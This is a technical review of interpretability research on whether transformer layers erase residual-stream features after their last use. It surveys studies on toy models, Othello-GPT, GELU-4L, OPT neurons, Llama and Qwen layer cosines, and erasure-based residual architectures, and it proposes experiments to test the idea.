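A feature can also become useless partway through a text. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on data from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and produce a token at each step. Someone who sees only the tokens can at best assign a probability to each hidden state. Shai and colleagues found that the residual stream represents these probabilities linearly.

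A forum post, *Toy transformers may represent belief state geometry*, extends this work by adding a random event, a coin flip, that affects the hidden state for only part of the sequence. The result of the flip remained in the stream long after it stopped mattering, although the author had expected the model to drop it then.

To check that the information was useless, the author removed the direction separating the model's average activations for the coin's two results. This greatly increased the loss while the coin still mattered, but didn't affect the accuracy of the predictions once the coin had become irrelevant.

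The author then narrowed the residual stream, expecting this to force the model to drop the old result, but it didn't. According to the author, the coin flip is still in the context, so attention can derive the result again whenever it is missing, and a narrow stream therefore doesn't really limit memory. The author thinks a state-space model would be a better test, because it can't look back at earlier tokens and has to carry information forward in its state.

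In later runs, the author trained models of different widths on sequences with many coins over six periods. The narrower models did lose information about coins that no longer mattered, starting with the oldest. The author concludes that transformers can predict optimally without keeping their representations minimal, and that what they drop depends on age as well as relevance.

These results are only indirect evidence about erasure, because a transformer starts a new residual stream at every position. If the coin flip is at token 10, the stream at token 50 contains the result only if an attention head copies it there. If the result is missing at token 50, attention heads may have stopped copying it, without any component subtracting it. Probing every layer at token 50 would distinguish the two explanations, because an erased result would appear in an early layer and disappear in a later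 one, while a result that was not copied would never appear.

The oldest coins are also the furthest back in the text, so heads may lose them because of distance rather than irrelevance. An experimenter could test this by keeping some early coins relevant until the end. If the narrow models kept these coins and dropped equally old ones that no longer mattered, relevance would be the better explanation.

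### Uses at later positions

A feature that doesn't help to predict the next token may still be needed, because attention heads at later positions can read it. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, distinguish three ways in which training can produce a feature at a given position:

- Direct learning: the feature helps to predict the next token.
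- Pre-caching: the feature helps with predictions at later positions, through attention.
- Circuit sharing: the feature is useful at other positions, and the model computes it here too because it applies the same weights everywhere.

A toy task from Rofin and colleagues shows why pre-caching matters for erasure. The first half of each sequence is random, and the second half repeats the tokens that most often followed "A" in the first half. To solve the task, the first attention layer marks every token that comes right after an "A", and the second attention layer uses these marks to predict the second half. The mark doesn't help predict the next token in the random half, but a model that erased it before the second attention layer would fail in the second half. When the researchers blocked the training signal for pre-caching, the models couldn't learn the task.

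Any test of need therefore has to measure the loss at all later positions. It also has to account for layer order, because a head reads the stream as it stands just before the head's own layer. If an eraser removes a feature in layer 10, a head in layer 12 at a later position can no longer read it, but heads in layers up to 10 still can.

Circuit sharing could explain why the coin models keep useless information. The weights that copy a coin's result while it matters also run after it has stopped mattering, and they will keep copying it unless the model learns to distinguish the two cases. Heads and neurons that erase features have the same limitation. Fixed weights can easily subtract a feature in layer 10 on every text, after the layers that use it have run. But to subtract the feature only when the text has made it irrelevant, the model must first compute that it is irrelevant.

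### The search proposed for Othello-GPT

In 2023, Neel Nanda suggested looking for memory management in Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer trained to predict legal moves from transcripts of random Othello games. The transcripts list only moves, but the model computes the state of the board. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a linear probe can detect whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. They also used the probe's directions to change the model's behaviour.

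Nanda proposed starting with neurons whose input and output weights have a very negative cosine similarity. He also named burial as a rival hypothesis. If features are buried, the model might repeatedly boost the ones it still needs so that they keep their share of the residual stream. He expected memory management to work roughly the same way in every game, which would help distinguish it from other features that happen to overlap with the one being tracked.

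As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published the search in Othello-GPT, but others have run its first step on language models. Gerstner and Schütze compared input and output weights in 12 models, and Kearney (2023), in *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, reported erasing and preserving neurons in GPT-2 and GPT-J. Kearney also plotted an MLP's output along a neuron's input direction against the MLP's input along that direction, with and without the neuron. Such a comparison can show how much the neuron subtracts, but not whether a later layer needed what it removed.

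Later work on Othello-GPT is mostly about how the model computes the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* and *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* both try to reverse-engineer that computation. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) uses a method close to Nanda's, comparing the weights of individual MLP neurons with the directions of board probes, but does so to show what the neurons represent.

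Some of these studies would still make the search easier. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the board representation is complete by the middle layers and that the model uses it to choose moves, so any erasure should come after that. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looked for a second copy of the board at the end of layer 5. The original probes were 99.4% accurate, but new probes trained after the researchers removed the original probes' directions from the stream were only 33% accurate, which is chance for three classes. No other linear copy seems to exist there, so if a later layer emptied the original directions, the information would probably not survive in an existing copy. The model could still move the information elsewhere while emptying those directions, so an experimenter would also have to train new probes after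 that layer.

In Othello, a disc's colour helps to predict the next move only if it affects which moves are legal, so researchers can compare squares that matter with squares that don't in the same layer of the same game. Rofin and colleagues made this distinction to study training. The table gives their 95% confidence intervals for how strongly each route pushed the model towards its final representation of a square (higher is stronger).

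| Route | Squares that affect the legal moves | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Training also pushes the model to represent the irrelevant squares, mainly through shared weights, but less strongly. So a probe may be less accurate on irrelevant squares in a late layer because the model never represented them as well as relevant ones, rather than because it erased them. If the projection ratio fell from one layer to the next for irrelevant squares but not for relevant ones, that would be evidence of erasure.

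### A test for need

A decisive experiment would find the last component that reads a feature, stop the model from removing the feature, and measure the effect. Suppose a component in layer 5 writes a vector b and a component in layer 10 removes it. The experimenter first takes b out of the layer 10 component's input, as Janiak and colleagues did in GELU-4L, so that the component no longer removes b but otherwise works as before. The experimenter then removes b manually, after a different layer in each run, and records the loss at that token position and all later positions. The table shows three possible outcomes with invented numbers.

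| When the experimenter removes b | Loss if b is unneeded and in the way | Loss if b is unneeded and harmless | Loss if later layers still need b |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 6 | 3.40 | 3.40 | 3.40 |
| After layer 8 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.20 |
| After layer 10, as the model does | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.10 |
| Never | 3.05 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

In the first two cases, removing b after layer 8 does not make the predictions worse, so the last component that uses b is in layer 7 or 8. The experimenter can identify that component by hiding b from one component at a time. Only the first case supports the full claim, because leaving b in the stream makes the predictions worse. In the second case, removing b does not improve the predictions, so the removal is probably a side effect of something else. In the third case, the model would predict better if it kept b for longer.

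The sorting models resemble the second case, but nobody has shown that they remove anything. The looped transformers constructed in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* would be a useful check on the method. In these models, a value left over from one pass corrupts the next by design, so the test should give the first result.

If leaving b in place raises the loss, the experimenter still has to rule out prediction suppression, by removing b from the unembedding's input only. If the loss stays high, b is disturbing later layers. Measuring how much b changes those layers' readings of other features, and restoring those readings one at a time, would show which changes raise the loss.

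Even then, the result could exaggerate the original benefit of erasing b. Later components may have adapted to its absence during training, so they might handle b badly even if they could once have learned to ignore it. One remedy is to continue training with the removal blocked. If the extra loss soon disappears and no other component starts to subtract b, the model can perform as well with b in place. If another component does start to subtract b, erasing it is probably useful. Dam and Gopalakrishnan saw no such replacement when they retrained Qwen2.5-0.5B without the leak from closed gates, but that leak affects almost every direction, so this is weak evidence about any particular feature.

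Comparing unneeded features with features still in use is just as important, because gated MLPs subtract a little of nearly every feature. Suppose the average projection ratio of unneeded features falls to 0.3 over four layers. If the ratio also falls to 0.3 for equally large features that later layers still use, the drop has nothing to do with need. If it stays at 0.9 for those features, need probably matters. The experimenter should also check whether later components write more of the features still in use, because this could keep their ratio high even if both groups undergo the same subtraction.

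Studying a trained model can't fully show whether an earlier layer removes b because later layers don't use it, or later layers don't use b because it is always removed. Training several sets of models would help. The experimenter could give some models a second task that requires the last layer to report b, and the others a second task of similar difficulty that doesn't involve b, then train each version with a wide and with a narrow residual stream. If models erase unneeded features to reduce interference, removal should be strongest in the narrow models that don't have to report b. If it is equally strong in the wide models, interference is probably not the reason.

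Existing studies have done parts of this experiment, but on different models.

| Step | Closest existing result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a component removes b because it reads b | Janiak and colleagues, for one head's output in GELU-4L | A test with a feature whose meaning is known |
| Find the last component that uses b | *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* | Evidence that the model itself removes b |
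| Block the removal and measure the loss | Dam and Gopalakrishnan, for the leak from closed gates | A test on one feature at a time |
| Measure interference with later features | None | The whole step |
| Compare needed and unneeded features | Rofin and colleagues in Othello-GPT; *Toy transformers may represent belief state geometry* with coins | Tracking of removal from layer to layer |
| Vary need and width during training | *Toy transformers may represent belief state geometry*, with streams of different widths | Separate control over which layers need the feature |

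GELU-4L is probably the easiest place to combine these steps, because researchers already know a head that writes a feature, L0H2, and six heads that remove its output. Only the MLP in layer 0, the components of layer 1 and the attention heads of layer 2 can use that output before the six heads have removed most of it. An experimenter could hide the output from all of these components but leave it in the six heads' value inputs, so that they still remove it. If the loss doesn't rise, the output had little use, though it may still help set the six heads' attention patterns, which would need a separate test. If those patterns don't depend on it either, the six heads are removing something that never helped the model, and the best-documented case of erasure is not an example of clearing a feature after its last use.

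## Do the same components remove the old feature and write the new one?

Some MLP neurons in OPT appear to remove the old feature and write the new one with a single output vector, which lowers the current token's score and raises the scores of likely next tokens. For attention heads and whole layers, existing measurements don't separate removal from writing. Nobody appears to have shown a later component reusing a direction that an earlier one cleared.

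### Three ways to replace a feature

In joint replacement, one component's output both subtracts the old feature and adds the new one. In separate replacement, two components in the same layer split the work, with one subtracting the old feature and the other adding the new one. In later reuse, one component clears a direction, and another writes something new along it some layers later.

To tell these apart, we can split a component's output Δ into a part along the old vector b and a part at right angles to it:

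Δ = αb + Δ⊥, where α = (Δ · b) / ‖b‖²

The number α is the projection ratio of the component's output onto b, and Δ⊥ is the rest of that output. In the table, the stream starts at (3, 2, 0), b is (0, 2, 0), and the new feature has size 1.5.

| Arrangement | What components add | Stream afterwards | Projection ratio onto b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint replacement | (0, −1.8, 1.5) | (3, 0.2, 1.5) | 0.1 |
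| Separate replacement | (0, −1.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1.5) | (3, 0.2, 1.5) | 0.1 |
| Later reuse | (0, −1.8, 0), and some layers later (0, 1.5, 0) | (3, 0.2, 0), then (3, 1.7, 0) | 0.1, then 0.85 |

The layer's total is the same whether the same components remove the old feature and write the new one or different components do each, so only measurements on individual heads and neurons can distinguish the two cases. Later reuse is easy to mistake for the old feature coming back, because the ratio rises to 0.85. To check, an experimenter could take the component that first wrote the old feature and replace its output with its output on another text. If the later component still adds 1.5, it is probably writing something new.

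One component could also overwrite b in place by removing 1.8 and writing 1.5 along the same direction. Its output would then be (0, −0.3, 0), the same as that of a component that removed 15% of b and added nothing.

A neuron that removes an old feature and writes a new one does both in a fixed ratio, because it always writes along the same vector. If that vector is −0.6 times the old direction plus 0.8 times the new one, doubling the activation doubles both changes. An attention head can subtract one feature and write another in unrelated amounts, because its value-output map acts separately on each feature it reads.

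### Neurons that promote and suppress at once

The token detectors in OPT are the best candidates for neurons that both remove an old feature and write a new one. In the 66-billion-parameter model, Voita and colleagues list a neuron in layer 1 that responds to forms of "title". Its output vector points most towards the tokens "holder" (0.08) and "holders" (0.07). The four tokens it points away from most are all forms of "title", at −0.06 to −0.09. At an activation of 5, the neuron adds 0.40 to the score of "holder" and subtracts up to 0.45 from the scores of the forms of "title", before the final normalisation.

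Voita and colleagues find it notable that one vector plays two such different roles. But ordinary training would tend to produce this combination even if clearing the old token had no benefit. Let u_v be the unembedding vector of token v and p_v the probability the model gives it. If we ignore normalisation and the layers in between, a training step changes an active neuron's output weights by a positive multiple of

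u_next − (the sum of p_v u_v over all tokens v)

where "next" is the token that actually follows. Suppose that at "title" the model gives 30% to a second "title" and 5% to "holder", which is correct. The step then adds 0.95 times the vector for "holder" and subtracts 0.30 times the vector for "title", along with small amounts of other tokens. Both ends of the output vector could therefore come from correcting one wrong prediction. The simplification is a large one for a neuron in layer 1, since most of the model lies between it and the output.

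Removing only the part of the output weights along the embedding of "title" would test the suppressing half by itself.

The same components can also move a feature to new directions instead of replacing it with a different one. According to *Through the Looking Glass*, the bottom two layers of its twelve-layer baseline model erase the input token and store it in different directions from those that represent tokens at the output. The information about the token therefore stays in the residual stream in a new form. If probes don't detect that form, this could also explain why their accuracy at identifying a token falls mostly in the early layers.

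### Erasing heads with other work to do

The six erasing heads in GELU-4L also do work unrelated to erasing, but this doesn't show that they write new features in place of the ones they remove. A head might subtract what L0H2 wrote and, independently, copy a word from earlier in the text.

Janiak and colleagues isolated the part of the heads' output that depends on L0H2's vector. Splitting this output into parts parallel and perpendicular to b would show whether the heads delete L0H2's signal or convert it. If the perpendicular part is close to zero, the heads only delete the signal. If it is large and varies with the input as b does, they write the same information in a new direction.

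In the forum version of their study, Janiak and colleagues suggest that later components could write different information along the cleared direction, or that the unembedding could read it. They left this to future work, and as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published a follow-up. GELU-4L offers little opportunity for reuse anyway, because only the layer 2 MLP, all of layer 3 and the unembedding come after the six heads.

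The median projection ratio would be a poor measure of reuse. If later components write new content along b with a positive sign in some texts and a negative sign in others, the median can stay near zero while the spread across texts grows. That growth would be evidence of reuse only if it exceeded the growth along comparable directions that no head had cleared.

### What whole layers add to the stream

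Most evidence from large models concerns whole layers. Csordás and colleagues, who also measured each layer's attention and MLP parts separately, found that most of the negative cosines between a layer's output and the stream in Llama 3.1 70B are in the first half of the model. At the depth where the cosine turns positive, the layers' outputs also become much smaller relative to the stream. The cosines followed much the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B and in Qwen 3 8B, 14B and 32B.

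In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) repeated the measurement on three versions of Qwen2.5 at each of four sizes, including models that DeepSeek had trained further for long reasoning. They recorded the layer at which the average cosine turns from negative to positive on three sets of questions: everyday text completion (HellaSwag), school maths (GSM8K) and competition maths (AIME24).

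| Model size | Number of layers | Layer where the cosine turns positive | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 16–20 | 61–75% |
| 7B | 28 | 11–20 | 43–75% |
| 14B | 48 | 26–32 | 56–69% |
| 32B | 64 | 42–46 | 67–73% |

The turning point is usually closer to two-thirds of the way through the model than to the middle, and its relative depth doesn't consistently rise or fall with model size. It comes later on competition maths than on school maths in only three of the 12 models, earlier in four and at the same layer in five. For the maths version of the 7B model, it is layer 11 on school maths and layer 16 on the other two sets. If layers subtracted features once they no longer needed them, harder problems might delay the turning point by keeping features in use for longer, but the measure is probably too coarse to show whether this happens.

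Both groups describe negative values as erasure, but several other changes also produce them. The table starts again from (3, 2, 0).

| What the layer does | What it adds | Stream afterwards | Cosine with the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes 90% of one feature | (0, −1.8, 0) | (3, 0.2, 0) | −0.55 |
| Removes 90% of it and writes a new feature | (0, −1.8, 4) | (3, 0.2, 4) | −0.23 |
| Shrinks everything by 20% | (−0.6, −0.4, 0) | (2.4, 1.6, 0) | −1 |
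| Rotates the stream by 30 degrees | (−0.40, −0.27, 1.80) | (2.60, 1.73, 1.80) | −0.26 |

Shrinking the whole residual stream gives the most negative cosine possible but erases nothing, because RMSNorm divides out the common factor and the next component reads the same input as before. Rotation also subtracts along the old direction, because the rotated vector has a smaller component in that direction. In the last row, the layer removes 13% of the old vector and writes the same content in a different direction. The stream in real models rotates with depth, so part of the negative cosine may come from rotation.

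The cosine between a layer's output and the stream can be negative even when the layer strengthens a feature. Stream vectors at neighbouring layers are often nearly parallel, and Csordás and colleagues attribute this to transformers keeping their representations in a narrow range of directions. Suppose the stream is (10, 1), where the first coordinate is a common part and the second is an informative feature. A layer that adds (−0.5, 1) doubles the feature and shrinks the common part by 5%, but its output has a cosine of −0.36 with the stream.

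*Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition* (2026) splits each update into a part along the whole stream x, αx, instead of along a single vector b, and a perpendicular part, Δ⊥. The new stream is then (1 + α)x + Δ⊥, which separates rescaling from other changes. In two Qwen3 models, the part along x remains substantial across layers. The paper compares the lengths of the two parts, which don't show whether a layer shrinks or enlarges the stream.

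Even a signed α measures only the stream as a whole. If a layer's output is 30% as long as the stream and has a cosine of −0.2 with it, α is −0.06. The layer could be reducing every feature by 6%, or removing a few completely and leaving the others alone. Distinguishing these cases requires the projection ratio for each feature.

The position of the negative values in the model gives some indirect support to clearing for reuse. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping layers in the first half changed later layers' outputs a lot, while skipping layers in the second half changed them much less. So the apparent subtraction happens while layers are still building on each other's results. Csordás and colleagues also infer that the information used in the second half must all be in the stream at once, which could make the stream's width a bottleneck. That would make earlier clearing useful, although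 it doesn't show that new features go into the cleared directions.

### Many small contributions that nearly cancel

There may be no identifiable component that removes the old feature. In the baseline model of *Through the Looking Glass*, contributions that lower the predicted token's score add up to a median of twenty times the net contribution, and they are spread across many components. When positive and negative contributions can offset each other, 53 components account for 90% of the net score, but when their sizes are added up regardless of sign, reaching 90% of the total takes 23,971 components, about half the model.

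The same happens at the inputs of MLP neurons, where erasure matters most. About a dozen earlier components account for 90% of what drives a neuron when positive and negative contributions can offset each other, but many thousands are needed when contributions are counted by absolute size. Most of what earlier components send to a neuron therefore cancels before it has any effect.

Cancellation on this scale doesn't require components that erase features. If a model had 46,080 components with equally large contributions of random sign, the sum of those contributions ignoring sign would typically be about 215 times the net, because the net grows only with the square root of the number of components. In the baseline model, that sum is about 41 times the net, with positive contributions adding up to 21 times the net and negative ones to 20 times. Unequal contributions lower the ratio, as does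 looking only at the token with the highest score. So the ratio alone is not evidence that one component responds to another.

*Through the Looking Glass* proposes that the opposing contributions come from work that carries the stream between layers and keeps it organised so that many features can share it. As evidence, it reports that a fixed linear map of the incoming stream reproduces three-quarters of what a layer adds, whatever token the model is about to predict. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that a restricted transformation of each position's own vector captures much of each layer's update, and concludes that the most important computation is concentrated in the rest of the update.

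A fixed map could erase features, but it could also rotate the stream or amplify parts of it. Its eigenvalues would help distinguish these effects. Values near −1 would mean removal, small negative values would mean general shrinking, and complex values would mean rotation.

In another experiment in the same paper, the model still produced the same token for 115 predictions when the experimenter kept a median of eight components active at that position and set all the others to zero. This doesn't show that a complete model could do without erasing features, because setting components to zero removes the unneeded features along with whatever would have erased them.

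The opposing contributions don't seem to target particular rival predictions either. The paper compared pairs of contexts with the same last four tokens but different confident predictions. In each context, the token predicted in the other context usually still received a positive net contribution to its score, and the components that lowered its score lowered it no more than any other token's. This fits general upkeep or chance cancellation better than dedicated suppressors.

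### Building erasure into the architecture

Designers can also decide in advance whether a layer erases as it writes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Delta Learning*, replace the usual addition with

x′ = x + β(v − k · x)k

Here k is a vector of length 1 along the attention or MLP layer's output, v is a target value, and β is a gate between 0 and 2. The layer computes v and β from the stream with a few extra weights. The term −β(k · x)k erases the stream's component along k, and βvk writes the new value. Components at right angles to k don't change. If the component along k is 2 and the target is 0.5, β = 1 changes it to 0.5, β = 0.5 moves it halfway, to 1.25, and β = 1.5 overshoots to −0.25.

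The delta update removes the old feature and writes the new one in its place, with one gate controlling both. A standard layer can add the same vector, but it must first compute how much of k the stream contains, and it reads the stream only after normalisation. The delta update reads the stream directly, so normalisation's varying divisor doesn't make the subtraction inaccurate.

Zhang and colleagues trained models with about 124 and 354 million parameters on 49 billion tokens. They also tried a version whose stream holds four values per entry, and "write-only" controls that keep the extra weights but drop the erasing term. The table covers the smaller models.

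| Model | Validation loss (nats) | Mean accuracy on eight tasks, one example given |
|---|---|---|
| Standard addition | 2.8543 | 48.56% |
| Delta update | 2.8482 | 48.73% |
| Delta update, write-only | 2.8608 | 47.37% |
| Delta update, stream four times as large | 2.8329 | 49.29% |
| The same, write-only | 2.8406 | 47.20% |

Dropping the erasing term raised the loss by 0.0126 nats with an ordinary stream and by 0.0077 with the larger one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the extra weights alone don't explain the improvement. With the larger stream, though, the write-only control keeps 64% of the improvement in loss over standard addition, so most of that improvement doesn't depend on erasing.

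The write-only controls provide little evidence about standard models, because they also discard the length of the layer's output, which a standard layer uses to control how much it writes. The gain over standard addition is more relevant, but it is small, at 0.0061 nats in the smaller model and 0.0014 in the larger one. With one training run per version, these gains could be chance. If standard transformers badly needed to erase and couldn't, an exact eraser in every layer should have helped more. Either they already subtract old features well enough, or old features do little harm in models of these sizes.

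Tying erasure to writing also has a drawback in linear attention, a related architecture in which a model updates a memory with each token. The delta rule clears the memory only at the address where it is about to write, so outdated content at other addresses stays. *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) gives the model separate addresses for erasing and writing. This memory is updated across tokens rather than layers, but the choice between joint and separate replacement is the same.

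Oh, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Residual Connections*, take the opposite approach and forbid a layer to change the stream along its existing direction. If f is the layer's output, the update is

x′ = x + f − sx, where s = (x · f) / ‖x‖²

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This keeps only the part of f at right angles to x. In image classifiers, the change raised accuracy on ImageNet from 71.09% to 75.45% for a transformer called ViT-B and from 67.42% to 70.17% for the smaller ViT-S. Convolutional networks gained less, and some lost slightly. In a standard ViT-S, the cosine between a layer's output and the stream fell during training and often became negative, so the pattern isn't unique to language models.

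This rule hardly prevents a layer from erasing a single feature. Suppose b is a tenth as long as the stream and at right angles to the rest of it. A layer that outputs −0.9b would normally leave 10% of b. Under the orthogonal rule, s is −0.009, so the layer leaves 10.9% of b and enlarges everything else by 0.9%. The rule mainly stops layers from shrinking or enlarging the whole stream. The image transformers improved under the rule, which suggests that their negative cosines reflected rescaling they didn't need. The improvement doesn't show whether they also removed individual features.
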